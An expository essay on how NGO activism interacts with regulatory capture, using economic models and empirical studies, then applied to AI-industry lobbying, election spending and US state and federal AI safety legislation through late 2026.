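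The toxic chemicals case shows one way private pressure depends on the state. American companies had released these chemicals for years, but outsiders could not compare the companies until a 1986 law made factories report their releases to the government, which began publishing the figures in June 1989. The reporting companies' shares fell when the first figures came out. A 1997 study by Konar and Cohen, which Maxwell and colleagues cite, found that the companies whose shares fell furthest then cut their releases by more than others in their industry. No rule required these cuts, but the pressure on the companies would have been far weaker without the reporting law. In Daubanes and Rochet's terms, the law had reduced the industry's opacity.

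The disclosure law is also an example of regulation that activism does not obviously displace. A limit on emissions leaves activists less to campaign about because it achieves what they would otherwise push for, while a duty to publish gives them material for their campaigns. Officials have to do little beyond collecting and publishing the numbers, so a captured agency has fewer decisions it can bend in industry's favor.

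### A seat at the table

Activists could also be given a formal place inside regulation, as the legal scholar and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in *Tripartism* (1991). They began with a problem familiar from the American air safety programme, that the closeness which lets regulators and companies cooperate also makes capture possible.

Their solution is to bring in a public-interest group as a third party with three rights. It can see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and sue or prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator. In the case of the dry cleaner, a tenants' association would get the inspector's vapour readings, attend the meetings with the owner, and be able to take the owner to court if the inspector did nothing.

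This would remedy several weaknesses of activism from outside. The tenants would make fewer mistakes because they would no longer have to guess at the harm. They could see for themselves whether the inspector was honest. They would also have less need for a boycott, which is expensive and hurts the owner whether or not the complaint is justified. Daubanes and Rochet similarly argue that a judge can make both sides reveal what they know, and they think this could have prevented a mistake like the Brent Spar.

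Third-party enforcement could also undermine some of the cooperation it was meant to protect. If a passengers' group could read the airlines' reports of their own errors and prosecute, the agency's promise to waive penalties would protect the airlines much less, and they might stop reporting. But such a group might also have learned years earlier of the unheeded warning about Southwest's aircraft. How much a third party helps depends on whether the greater danger is companies hiding problems from the agency or the agency keeping quiet about problems it knows of.

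The main objection to giving an activist group a seat in regulatory negotiations is that the group can also be captured. A company that has won over an inspector can learn to win over a tenants' association with donations, jobs or flattery, and the association's presence would then make a bad decision look fair. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the seat contestable, so that a group that becomes too lenient risks losing its place to a rival that will expose its leniency. This works only if rivals have the money and knowledge to take over, and if whoever awards the seat is not captured too, since a captured agency will prefer the most agreeable group.

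Daubanes and Rochet's 2013 results also assume that activists cannot be bought, and they accept that the results would suffer if industry could manipulate the activists. They mention that people suspect some activists of working for a target's competitors, and that governments might respond by certifying groups. France was then planning a law under which only 16 officially recognised consumer associations could bring class actions, lawsuits on behalf of many people at once. Such a list would exclude a group created by a competitor, but companies would also know which 16 organisations to win over.

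## Do real activist groups behave as the models assume?

A list of approved associations, like the one France planned, makes sense only if companies can buy some groups. Daubanes and Rochet assume that companies can't. They also assume that activist groups operate where an industry would otherwise capture its regulator, and that the harm these groups try to prevent is the harm the public suffers. Real groups fit these assumptions to varying degrees.

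### Lobbying and criticism in nine industries

In the online appendix to their 2019 article, Daubanes and Rochet compare corporate lobbying with NGO criticism of companies in the United States from 2002 to 2014. They sort companies into nine sectors, such as agribusiness, finance and health. The average sector spent $268 million a year on lobbying. They measure activism by counting negative reports, of which 268 American NGOs published 5,004 about 738 American companies, or about 43 per sector per year. One is a 2003 letter in which two groups urged Ford to build cars that use less fuel.

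They first ask whether NGOs criticise a sector more when its lobbying has just increased. They use a regression, a statistical method for separating one influence from others, to remove permanent differences between sectors and anything that affects all sectors in the same year. In the 108 observations, a $100 million rise in a sector's lobbying goes with 13 more negative reports. A rise that large is very unusual. The nine sectors together increased their lobbying by about $106 million a year, so a typical sector's increase would go with only one or two extra reports.

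Daubanes and Rochet also test whether NGO reports predict later lobbying. When NGOs publish 50 more reports about a sector, its lobbying spending the next year is $32 million lower, about 12 percent of the average. They present their first result as compatible with activists responding to lobbying and this one with activists deterring it, but call both only suggestive.

The second result fits their model less well than it seems to. In the model, activists mobilise only against firms that lobby anyway, so criticism should be most common where lobbying is heaviest. But in the second regression, more criticism goes with less lobbying, both in the same year and in the next.

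The first result is also weaker when Daubanes and Rochet use the amount of lobbying instead of the increase. They suggest that influence lasts longer than a year, which their model leaves out. If so, spending should build up influence over time, and the sectors that lobby heavily every year should attract the most criticism. Health and finance spent the most on lobbying, but health attracted relatively few reports.

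Even a perfect fit would not show that lobbying causes activism. When a bank fails or an oil well blows out, NGOs criticise the industry and the industry lobbies against new rules, so criticism and lobbying both rise although neither side is responding to the other. The regression removes shocks that hit every sector at once, but not a shock that hits only banks. The following year, once Congress has voted on the new rules, the banks may cut their lobbying, and it will look as if the criticism had deterred them. The sample is also closer to nine independent observations than to 108, because each sector's figures in successive years are closely related.

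Daubanes and Rochet also compare yearly totals for all sectors and find a very strong negative correlation (−0.92) between criticism and the next year's lobbying. But lobbying grew over the period, so anything that declined steadily would have correlated negatively with it, whether or not it deterred lobbying. The correlation also implies that NGOs published fewer reports in the later years, which is hard to reconcile with an article about the rise of activism, unless the database missed more of the later ones.

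Better evidence would come from a change in an industry's influence unrelated to its conduct. Daubanes and Rochet cite research showing that lobbyists follow the politicians they know from one congressional committee to another. When a politician changes committee, some companies gain a well-connected lobbyist and others lose one. If NGOs then turned their attention to the companies that had gained one, before any scandal, the shift would be hard to explain except as a response to influence.

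### How activists choose their targets

Later work suggests that activists target companies the public has heard of. A Paris School of Economics summary of Hatte and Koenig's *The Geography of NGO Activism against Multinational Corporations* (2021) reports that each sector's share of campaigns is proportional to its share of global brands. Brand recognition may explain Daubanes and Rochet's figures better than lobbying does, since defence and construction, which attracted the fewest reports, sell little to ordinary consumers. Daubanes and Rochet suggest that activists may find the defence and health industries less transparent, which could also be true.

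Activists' preference for companies with brands is sensible, because a group that wants to hurt a company needs customers who can go elsewhere. Activists can also reach companies without a brand through those that have one, as the Rainforest Action Network did when it pressed Citigroup over the projects the bank financed. But the preference for brands means that activists don't necessarily go where regulators are weakest.

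Suppose activists ignore lobbying and act only on their own information. If influence costs 0.8, the hostile group from the running example, with good information (σ = 10), would still stop most bad projects that a captured regulator approved, so the firm would still not find lobbying worthwhile. But the group would no longer trust an honest regulator's approval and would still stop 12 percent of good projects. Each mistake reduces welfare by 11, so welfare would be about 3.7 instead of 4.8, though still far above the 0.6 without activists. If influence cost 1.4, however, the firm would not lobby even without activists, and the group would reduce welfare from 4.8 to 3.7.

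Activists who choose targets by brand therefore help in well-known industries where regulators are weak and do some damage where regulators are strong. An unknown industry with a captured regulator stays at 0.6 because nobody is watching it.

### Gifts to non-profits

In their 2013 paper, Daubanes and Rochet describe activists as "perfectly insensitive to monetary incentives", meaning that once a company crosses a line, no payment could persuade them to give up. The paper gives ideology and reputation as reasons, since a group known for compromising would lose its power to threaten. Under this assumption, neither society nor a company can control activists by paying them, whereas a contract can control the outside auditors whom shareholders hire to check on a company's internal ones.

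Companies do give money to non-profits, though, and the gifts seem to have an effect. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied the public comments that American agencies invite on proposed rules. Officials have reason to discount what a company says about a rule that affects its profits, and to take more notice if a charity agrees. The researchers matched almost a million comments that organisations made from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of gifts from the foundations of large companies.

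They found that a non-profit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if it had received a gift from the company in that year or the year before. They compared each pair of company and non-profit with itself over time, so a lasting shared interest, such as that of drug companies and health charities in drugs, can't alone explain the result. In their strictest test the increase was 46 percent. In that test, gifts made in the year after a comment were not linked to a similar increase, which counts against the idea that companies were rewarding friendly non-profits.

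After a gift, the text of a non-profit's comment was slightly closer to its donor's, by about 5 to 6 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation between comments), but the two were no more alike in tone. The effect on officials was larger. When a recent recipient had also commented, the agency's explanation of the final rule was closer to the donor's comment by 16 percent of a standard deviation. Agencies that usually name commenters cited the donor 33 percent more often. Accounting for the companies' spending on lobbyists did not change these results.

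Bertrand and colleagues suggest that either non-profits sell their opinions, or companies find non-profits that already agree with them and pay them to speak up. Even in the second case, officials who don't know about the money will overestimate how much independent support the company has. The study can't fully separate the two explanations, although it is hard to believe that companies time their gifts so well without expecting anything in return.

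Some activist groups appear to have sold their support or silence to industry. Save the Children dropped its campaign for taxes on sugary drinks in several American states and cities in 2010, after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo the year before. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from an electricity company and sent the state regulator comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. The regulator cited those comments when it cut its energy-saving targets by 90 percent. A coal company, explaining that "we only give money to our friends", ended its grant to the NAACP's St Louis branch after the branch criticised coal to the federal environment agency.

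The companies in the study gave about $251 million a year to non-profits that commented on the same rules as they did, nearly half as much as they spent lobbying the same agencies. An earlier article, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimates that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount two and a half times what companies give through their political action committees, which fund election campaigns.

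None of this quite tests Daubanes and Rochet's assumption. Most of the non-profits in the data are not activist groups. They include churches, hospitals and research centres that would never organise a boycott. Groups that specialise in research or policy seemed less responsive to gifts, though that result is statistically weak. A company that fears a boycott also wants to buy silence, which wouldn't show up in the public comments to regulators that the study covers. Save the Children is the most relevant case, because it stopped doing something its donors disliked.

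### What it would cost to buy the activists

The running example shows what a company would gain from buying silence. When influence costs 0.8 and the activists have good information, the firm doesn't lobby, and it earns 8 on average because the honest regulator rejects the one project in five that is bad. If it could silence the activists, it could pay 1.2 for a captured regulator and earn 10, or 8.8 after lobbying. So it would pay the activists up to 0.8. If they accepted, welfare would fall from 4.8 to 0.6, as though they had never existed. (This treats the gift as a transfer that wastes nothing.)

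The activists in the original example, who discount profit by 20 percent, would accept the firm's offer only if they valued money in their own budget more than four times as much as sparing the public the same amount of harm. By their own standards, a bad project that goes ahead is a loss of 17. This would now happen in one case in five, an average loss of 3.4, and the firm can offer at most 0.8. The firm can never afford to compensate anyone who cares fully about the harm, because a bad project does more harm than it earns.

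It may not be rare for a group to drop a campaign in return for a gift. A charity with a funding crisis and ten other programmes to run could easily persuade itself that the gift does more good than one campaign. The risk is greatest where only one group monitors a company, because a company that faces several groups, each able to stop a project alone, has to buy them all off. The Paris School of Economics reports that a small number of associations publish most of the information on companies, so there may often be only one or two to buy off.

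Exposure gives some protection against corporate influence on activist groups. GLAAD, a gay rights group, endorsed a merger involving AT&T after taking money from the company's foundation. When journalists revealed this, GLAAD's president and six board members resigned. In 2019 the NAACP's national office warned its branches about the energy companies' methods. But these corrections came after the groups had spoken, and they depended on someone finding out. Bertrand and colleagues could trace only gifts that went through foundations, since companies don't have to report direct gifts in the same way.

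Activists' refusal to take money to drop a campaign also has a benefit. If they accepted it, they would have a reason to threaten harmless projects too, because the owners of those projects would also pay to be left alone.

### What donors pay for

Even a group that refuses company money needs donors, who have their own views. Daubanes and Rochet (2016) take the activists' bias against profit, β, as given in their model, while Heyes and Oestreich's *The Optimal NGO Chief* (2017) examines who chooses that bias.

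In one model, an agency and an NGO jointly put pressure on companies. The agency inspects companies and publishes what it finds, and the NGO works on public opinion so that a company caught misbehaving suffers more. A company complies if doing so costs less than the expected penalty, which is the chance of exposure times the damage from it. Suppose that compliance costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of exposure is 50 percent and the damage is 1.2. The expected penalty is then 0.6, so 60 percent of companies comply. If the NGO raises the damage to 1.5, compliance rises to 75 percent. But the agency might decide that it can inspect less because the public is so angry. If the chance of exposure drops to 40 percent, compliance falls back to 60 percent, and the NGO has spent its money for nothing. In other circumstances the agency responds by inspecting more.

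Donors who anticipate how others react to an NGO will choose one partly for those reactions. Heyes and Oestreich conclude that donors typically do best by funding a group whose values differ from their own. They think this could explain why mild-mannered people give to Greenpeace, and why some committed environmentalists support the more conciliatory WWF.

Daubanes and Rochet's model supports the idea, although it leaves out donors. In the running example, a hostile group could deter lobbying where an equally informed but unbiased group failed, so a donor who cared equally about profit and harm should fund the hostile group. One cannot infer from a group's extreme views that its supporters share them or are making a mistake.

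Donors also affect when a group acts. In *NGO Activism*, Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2024) studied about 2,500 campaigns against American companies from 2010 to 2021 and found that NGOs were five to six times more likely to launch one in the week of a company's annual shareholder meeting than in other weeks. Reporters are paying attention then, but it is a poor time to change anything because most shareholders have already voted. At Microsoft's 2023 meeting, shareholders had cast more than 85 percent of the votes in advance.

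Groups founded after 2000 received more donations in years when they campaigned on the day of a meeting, while older groups saw no clear change. Experienced groups tended to campaign in the months before the meeting, when they could still affect votes and negotiations. Fioretti and colleagues explain this as a career path in which a group first builds a reputation and then uses it to influence companies.

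The evidence on donations is thin because it comes from the tax returns of 115 American groups, which give only yearly figures. The evidence on influence is stronger. Fioretti and colleagues checked their results with an index that ranks fashion companies on openness and is released around the anniversary of the Rana Plaza factory collapse in Bangladesh. Its publishers therefore cannot time the release to suit a particular company's meeting. The effects were similar in direction and size to those in the full data. Daubanes and Rochet's regressions have no comparable source of accidental variation.

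If publicity brings in donations, mobilising costs the group less. In the original example, mobilising costs 0.2 per unit and the group stops a project when it expects harm of at least 12. If donations cover half the cost, the threshold falls to 10. If they cover all of it, the threshold falls to 8, below the average harm of 8.2, and the group becomes "extremist" in Daubanes and Rochet's sense, opposing everything a captured regulator approves. A group can therefore become extremist without holding extreme opinions if its campaigns pay for themselves. Society still bears the full cost, because the campaigns use the same staff time and advertising whoever pays for them.

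A group that needs publicity may also prefer a public fight to a quiet concession. This could help explain why real campaigns happen, even though firms in the model always give in before a campaign starts.

Fioretti and colleagues found no meaningful change in companies' sales around the campaigns, so the fall in Shell's petrol sales during the Brent Spar boycott was evidently unusual. In their data, campaigns seem to work through shareholders, and work best when ownership is neither concentrated in a few hands nor scattered among a great many. Fioretti and colleagues infer that campaigns give dispersed shareholders a signal that helps them act together, unless there are so many that each leaves the effort to others. Companies with very concentrated or very scattered ownership may have less to fear from a campaign than the model assumes, and therefore less reason to stop lobbying.

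### Whom activists speak for

Activists are unelected. Regulators answer, at least on paper, to a minister or legislature that voters can remove, while Greenpeace answers to its donors and board. Critics also say that activists choose companies that make good headlines, and the findings on brands and shareholder meetings support this. The groups are also concentrated in a few countries, with four accounting for 60 percent of campaigns worldwide, according to the Paris School of Economics. Hatte and Koenig found that distance, national borders and the lack of a common language all reduce the number of campaigns.

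The usual reply is that activists don't need a mandate because they can't force anyone to do anything. If the public disagrees with a boycott, the boycott fails. This check is weaker when the pressure comes from investors, because shareholders vote in proportion to what they own. The public can also be mistaken about the facts, as it was about how much oil was in the Brent Spar.

Daubanes and Rochet describe NGO activism as a "direct intervention of the public", but their model contains no public, only activists who are assumed to feel the harm that everyone else suffers. This hardly matters if activists deter lobbying and trust honest approvals, because they then never stop anything.

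Activism can fail to deter harmful projects when activists care too little about the victims. Suppose a project's harm falls on a distant country, and activists with good information count it at half its true size. They would need to be almost certain that a project was bad before acting, and their chance of stopping a bad one would fall from 73 percent to about 15 percent. At an influence cost of 0.8, lobbying would become profitable again, and welfare would be about 0.9 instead of 4.8. Activists may overlook the very people whose own governments protect them least.

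Activists can also win over the regulator. *Dear RegBlog*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for less regulation, complains that scholars of capture look only at industry. Its main example is the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group with $130 million in annual revenue. President Obama appointed several of the group's officials to the Environmental Protection Agency, and the *New York Times* reported that three of the group's lobbyists had drafted the blueprint for his main climate rule. *Dear RegBlog* argues that the group benefits too, since donors like to support an organisation that writes the rules.

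Carpenter and Moss's test for capture applies to this case as much as to the oil industry. The group clearly wanted to influence the agency and acted to do so. But the writer also has to show that policy moved away from the public interest, and for this mostly relies on the claim that Americans care less about global warming than the group does. For a rule on mercury from power plants, the writer gives the yearly cost of $10 billion but no figure for the benefits. An elected president also chose the officials, and Carpenter and Moss are reluctant to speak of capture when voters can judge the politicians responsible. The writer also guesses that policy groups now capture agencies more often than industry does, but admits to having "no empirical data" for this.

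Still, this is possible, and Daubanes and Rochet's model can accommodate it by making the regulator's bias negative, so that a regulator that favours activists counts a pound of profit as less than a pound. In the example, a good project earns 10 and does harm of 4, so the regulator approves it until the bias reaches −0.6, where a pound of profit counts for only 40 pence. A regulator somewhat sympathetic to activists would therefore make the same decisions as an honest one. Beyond −0.6, it would reject every project, good or bad, and welfare would be zero. That is worse than the 0.6 society gets when the industry has captured the regulator at an influence cost of 0.8, and no activist group would have reason to object.

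## Has the AI industry captured its regulation?

In the United States, no agency has to approve a powerful AI model before a company releases it, so the industry has no such regulator to capture. The political fight has mostly been over whether lawmakers will write binding safety rules at all, and whether Congress or the states will write them. Daubanes and Rochet leave lawmakers out of their model, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, whether an industry deliberately turned policy away from the public interest, also applies to lawmakers.

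### Lobbying in Washington

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, analyzed these reports in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). It found that 11 large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than a year earlier. From April to June, Meta spent nearly $6 million, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists.

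The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) uses a broader count of those three companies' spending, so its figures don't match Issue One's. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* estimates that the three spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61 percent more than a year before. It estimates their spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta again spent more than any other large technology company in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

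These totals cover lobbying for very different things. Meta's lobbyists also work on child safety and privacy. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic's lobbyists raised. Anthropic wants more regulation than most of its rivals do, so its lobbying spending isn't evidence that it is trying to weaken the rules. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, accuses Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft, among others, of pushing for a federal ban on state AI laws.

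These sums are modest next to the $268 million a year that the average sector in Daubanes and Rochet's data spent. But their model depends on the cost of influence relative to the size of the project, and the projects here are enormous. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, and Nvidia is worth more than any other company. The three have spent less than a thousandth of one percent of their combined value on federal lobbying this year. We can't tell from this what it would cost to sway Congress, but they could clearly afford to spend far more.

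### Whose election money?

Much larger sums go into elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. In its case study *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter rules on election money, counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 midterms. The money went to super PACs and to non-profits that don't have to name their donors.

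That total includes money from Anthropic, which funds the side that wants regulation. The company made two donations of $20 million to Public First Action, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Earle calls the recipient a super PAC, but Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes it as a non-profit linked to the Public First network and says Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. If the Campaign Legal Center counted both donations, a little over $140 million came from everyone else.

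The opposing network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. Meta has its own political groups, including one for California (Issue One 2025). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a *New York Times* report that Meta set aside $65 million to elect friendly state officials.

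The side that favours regulation also has money. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on races in this election cycle. One of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, is backed by technology workers and raised $11.7 million.

The cryptocurrency industry also spent heavily, and reports often add the two together. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a joint total of $250 million. The later *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts crypto's part at $170 million. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which matches the $79 million across 68 congressional seats that Stan takes from White's spending tracker. The AI figure covers both camps.

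The most expensive AI contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The industry's money may have helped to defeat Bores, but his side spent nearly twice as much, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

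Leading the Future may still have gained influence that doesn't show up in election results. A large fund influences lawmakers much as mobilisation influences companies in Daubanes and Rochet's model, because a politician who believes the threat gives way before anyone runs an attack advert. Jacob Eliosoff, a crypto investor, told Curi that he gave money to candidates open to AI regulation because he feared politicians would feel unable to speak.

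### What happened to the bills

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to publish a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Lawmakers made many of the amendments Anthropic asked for. They replaced a planned new state agency with a small board, dropped the threat of perjury charges, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

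The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, whatever their use, and could give the public a false sense of security. The industry had lobbied for a veto, but academics and prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill, so the lobbying was only one possible cause. Carpenter's proposal to define the public interest by existing laws doesn't help identify capture here either, because the dispute was about whether to have such a law.

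A year later, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It relies on public disclosure. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all developers of the most powerful models must publish a report with each new model. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about serious safety incidents, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. An earlier draft required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote.

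New York's RAISE Act changed even more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After technology trade groups lobbied for changes, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on amendments with lawmakers and signed the law in December 2025. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and most of the text now follows California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. About a month before the signing, Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps fund, announced that it would target Bores because of the original bill.

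RAISE offers the best evidence of industry influence among the bills, because the stronger text had already passed and can be compared with the amended version. But lawmakers accepted the amendments, and Hochul could reasonably have wanted New York's rules to match California's.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What developers must disclose | Outside audits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plan; incidents within 72 hours | Yes, every year |
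| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework; a report with each new model; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Congress, FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Model descriptions; risk assessments; incidents | Yes |
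| White House accord | Voluntary | No legal duty | Promised |

The fines in the state laws are small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. These laws therefore work less like a permit system and more like the 1986 law that made American factories report their toxic releases. They give outsiders information and rely on them to use it.

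### The attempt to override the states

Many AI companies would prefer one federal law to 50 state ones. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) found this demand consistent across the industry's super PACs, which argue that a patchwork of rules would slow development and help China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to block enforcement that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The following month, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

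In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that offered the states' defenders new federal rules in return for a three-year limit on state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and barred states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also required audits twice a year, and that unions, consumer groups and House Democrats opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

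Obernolte, Trahan and others followed in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that increase with the developer's size. The audits would go further than California's law, so a federal override wouldn't necessarily benefit companies that want less supervision. The effect depends largely on whether Congress keeps the audits or drops them, as California did, when it removes the states' powers.

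In the running example, an honest regulator costs the firm 2 per project on average, so the firm would pay up to 2 per project to capture the regulator or prevent it from existing. A company would fight harder over a law than over an inspector because a law covers every project. If a three-year freeze spared the firm an honest regulator for ten projects, the freeze would be worth 20 to the firm. Society would lose 3 per project, or 30 in total, before counting any lobbying.

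### A voluntary accord

The White House has meanwhile negotiated promises directly with the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before those standards are due.

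The accord includes audits, which neither state law requires. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and breaking a voluntary promise is not illegal. Companies on both sides of the fight over regulation have joined the accord, and experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that such industry-wide promises weaken demand for a law the most. If members of Congress conclude that the audits are already happening, the FRONTIER Act could lose support.

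The case for capture is also stronger in the White House than in the state capitals. Issue One points out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Marc Andreessen all sit on the White House's AI advisory council. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's gifts to Trump's inaugural fund brought clear "returns" in influence. Such access could have let the industry shape the accord, but it doesn't prove that the government would otherwise have demanded more. Trump also openly opposed state AI laws, and Carpenter and Moss hesitate to call it capture when voters chose a politician who favours looser rules.

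### What the midterms showed

The elections of November 2026 seem at first to be strong evidence against capture. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their success to anger over data centres. White found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the races they lost and $28.3 million on the ones they won.

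Most of that lost money came from crypto, which spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. AI money in the nine defeats White counts totals only about $7 million, and nearly $1 million of that came from Public First, which wants regulation. Leading the Future's only large loss was in South Carolina, where the Republican Darline Graham lost a Senate race despite AI spending of $4.1 million by White's count and $4.8 million by Stan's. In Colorado, Public First was on the winning side.

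AI super PACs lost few competitive races partly because they avoided them. Sledge calculated, just before the vote, that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The two main networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, and Leading the Future spent most of its later money on safe seats. White describes crypto groups' spending on safe seats as a way to buy or reward loyalty while improving their record of wins. A member who won a safe seat and owes the industry a favour still votes on AI laws, so the results in competitive races are a poor measure of the influence that the money bought.

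The election did make influence over lawmakers look more expensive. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. Shares also fall for other reasons, but a loss that large suggests investors did not think the industry controlled Congress whoever won.

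None of this amounts to a mandate for safety laws. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centres near them, mainly because they worried about the environment and their quality of life. A politician can satisfy those voters by blocking a data centre, without changing the rules on how companies test their models. Any federal law will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

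### Rivals on opposite sides

Some critics worry most about the companies that ask for regulation. Earle quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, who says of the AI companies, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that capture is the wrong word because big business created the rules. Stigler made the same complaint about licences earlier.

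The laws so far fit that complaint poorly. California's heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, which include Anthropic and exclude nearly every start-up. The FRONTIER Act would also put heavier duties on larger developers. Rules can still favour companies that helped write them, for example by making one company's existing safety practices the standard for everyone. Anthropic did shape the text of SB 1047, but its changes weakened the bill, so they were probably not meant to burden competitors.

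The split also breaks an assumption of Daubanes and Rochet's model, in which a single firm lobbies for the whole industry. Suppose that influence costs 0.8 per unit of bias and a rival firm can push the regulator the other way at the same price. The first firm would spend at most 2, which buys a bias of 2.5. The regulator will reject bad projects if the rival brings the bias below 1.5, which costs just over 0.8. The rival can therefore block capture for less than half of what the first firm is willing to pay. This only works if the rival wants bad projects stopped, which will not always be in Anthropic's interest. No developer has a reason to push back on questions where they all agree, such as keeping fines low.

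Research on AI capture does not yet reflect this split. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, who worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned the industry's power to set the agenda, 13 its direct advocacy and 10 its influence over academics. These were opinions about risks, from a time when hardly any AI safety laws existed. The Campaign Legal Center's study has better evidence of what companies spend, but it doesn't compare bills before and after lobbying, as Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

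On that test, the industry has weakened and delayed American rules without capturing lawmakers outright. The changes to RAISE are the clearest shift in its favour, and the failed attempts to override state laws show the limits of its power. Even the states that lost the most in these negotiations still have disclosure laws they lacked in 2024, so the result looks closer to what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture than to the total capture in Daubanes and Rochet's model.

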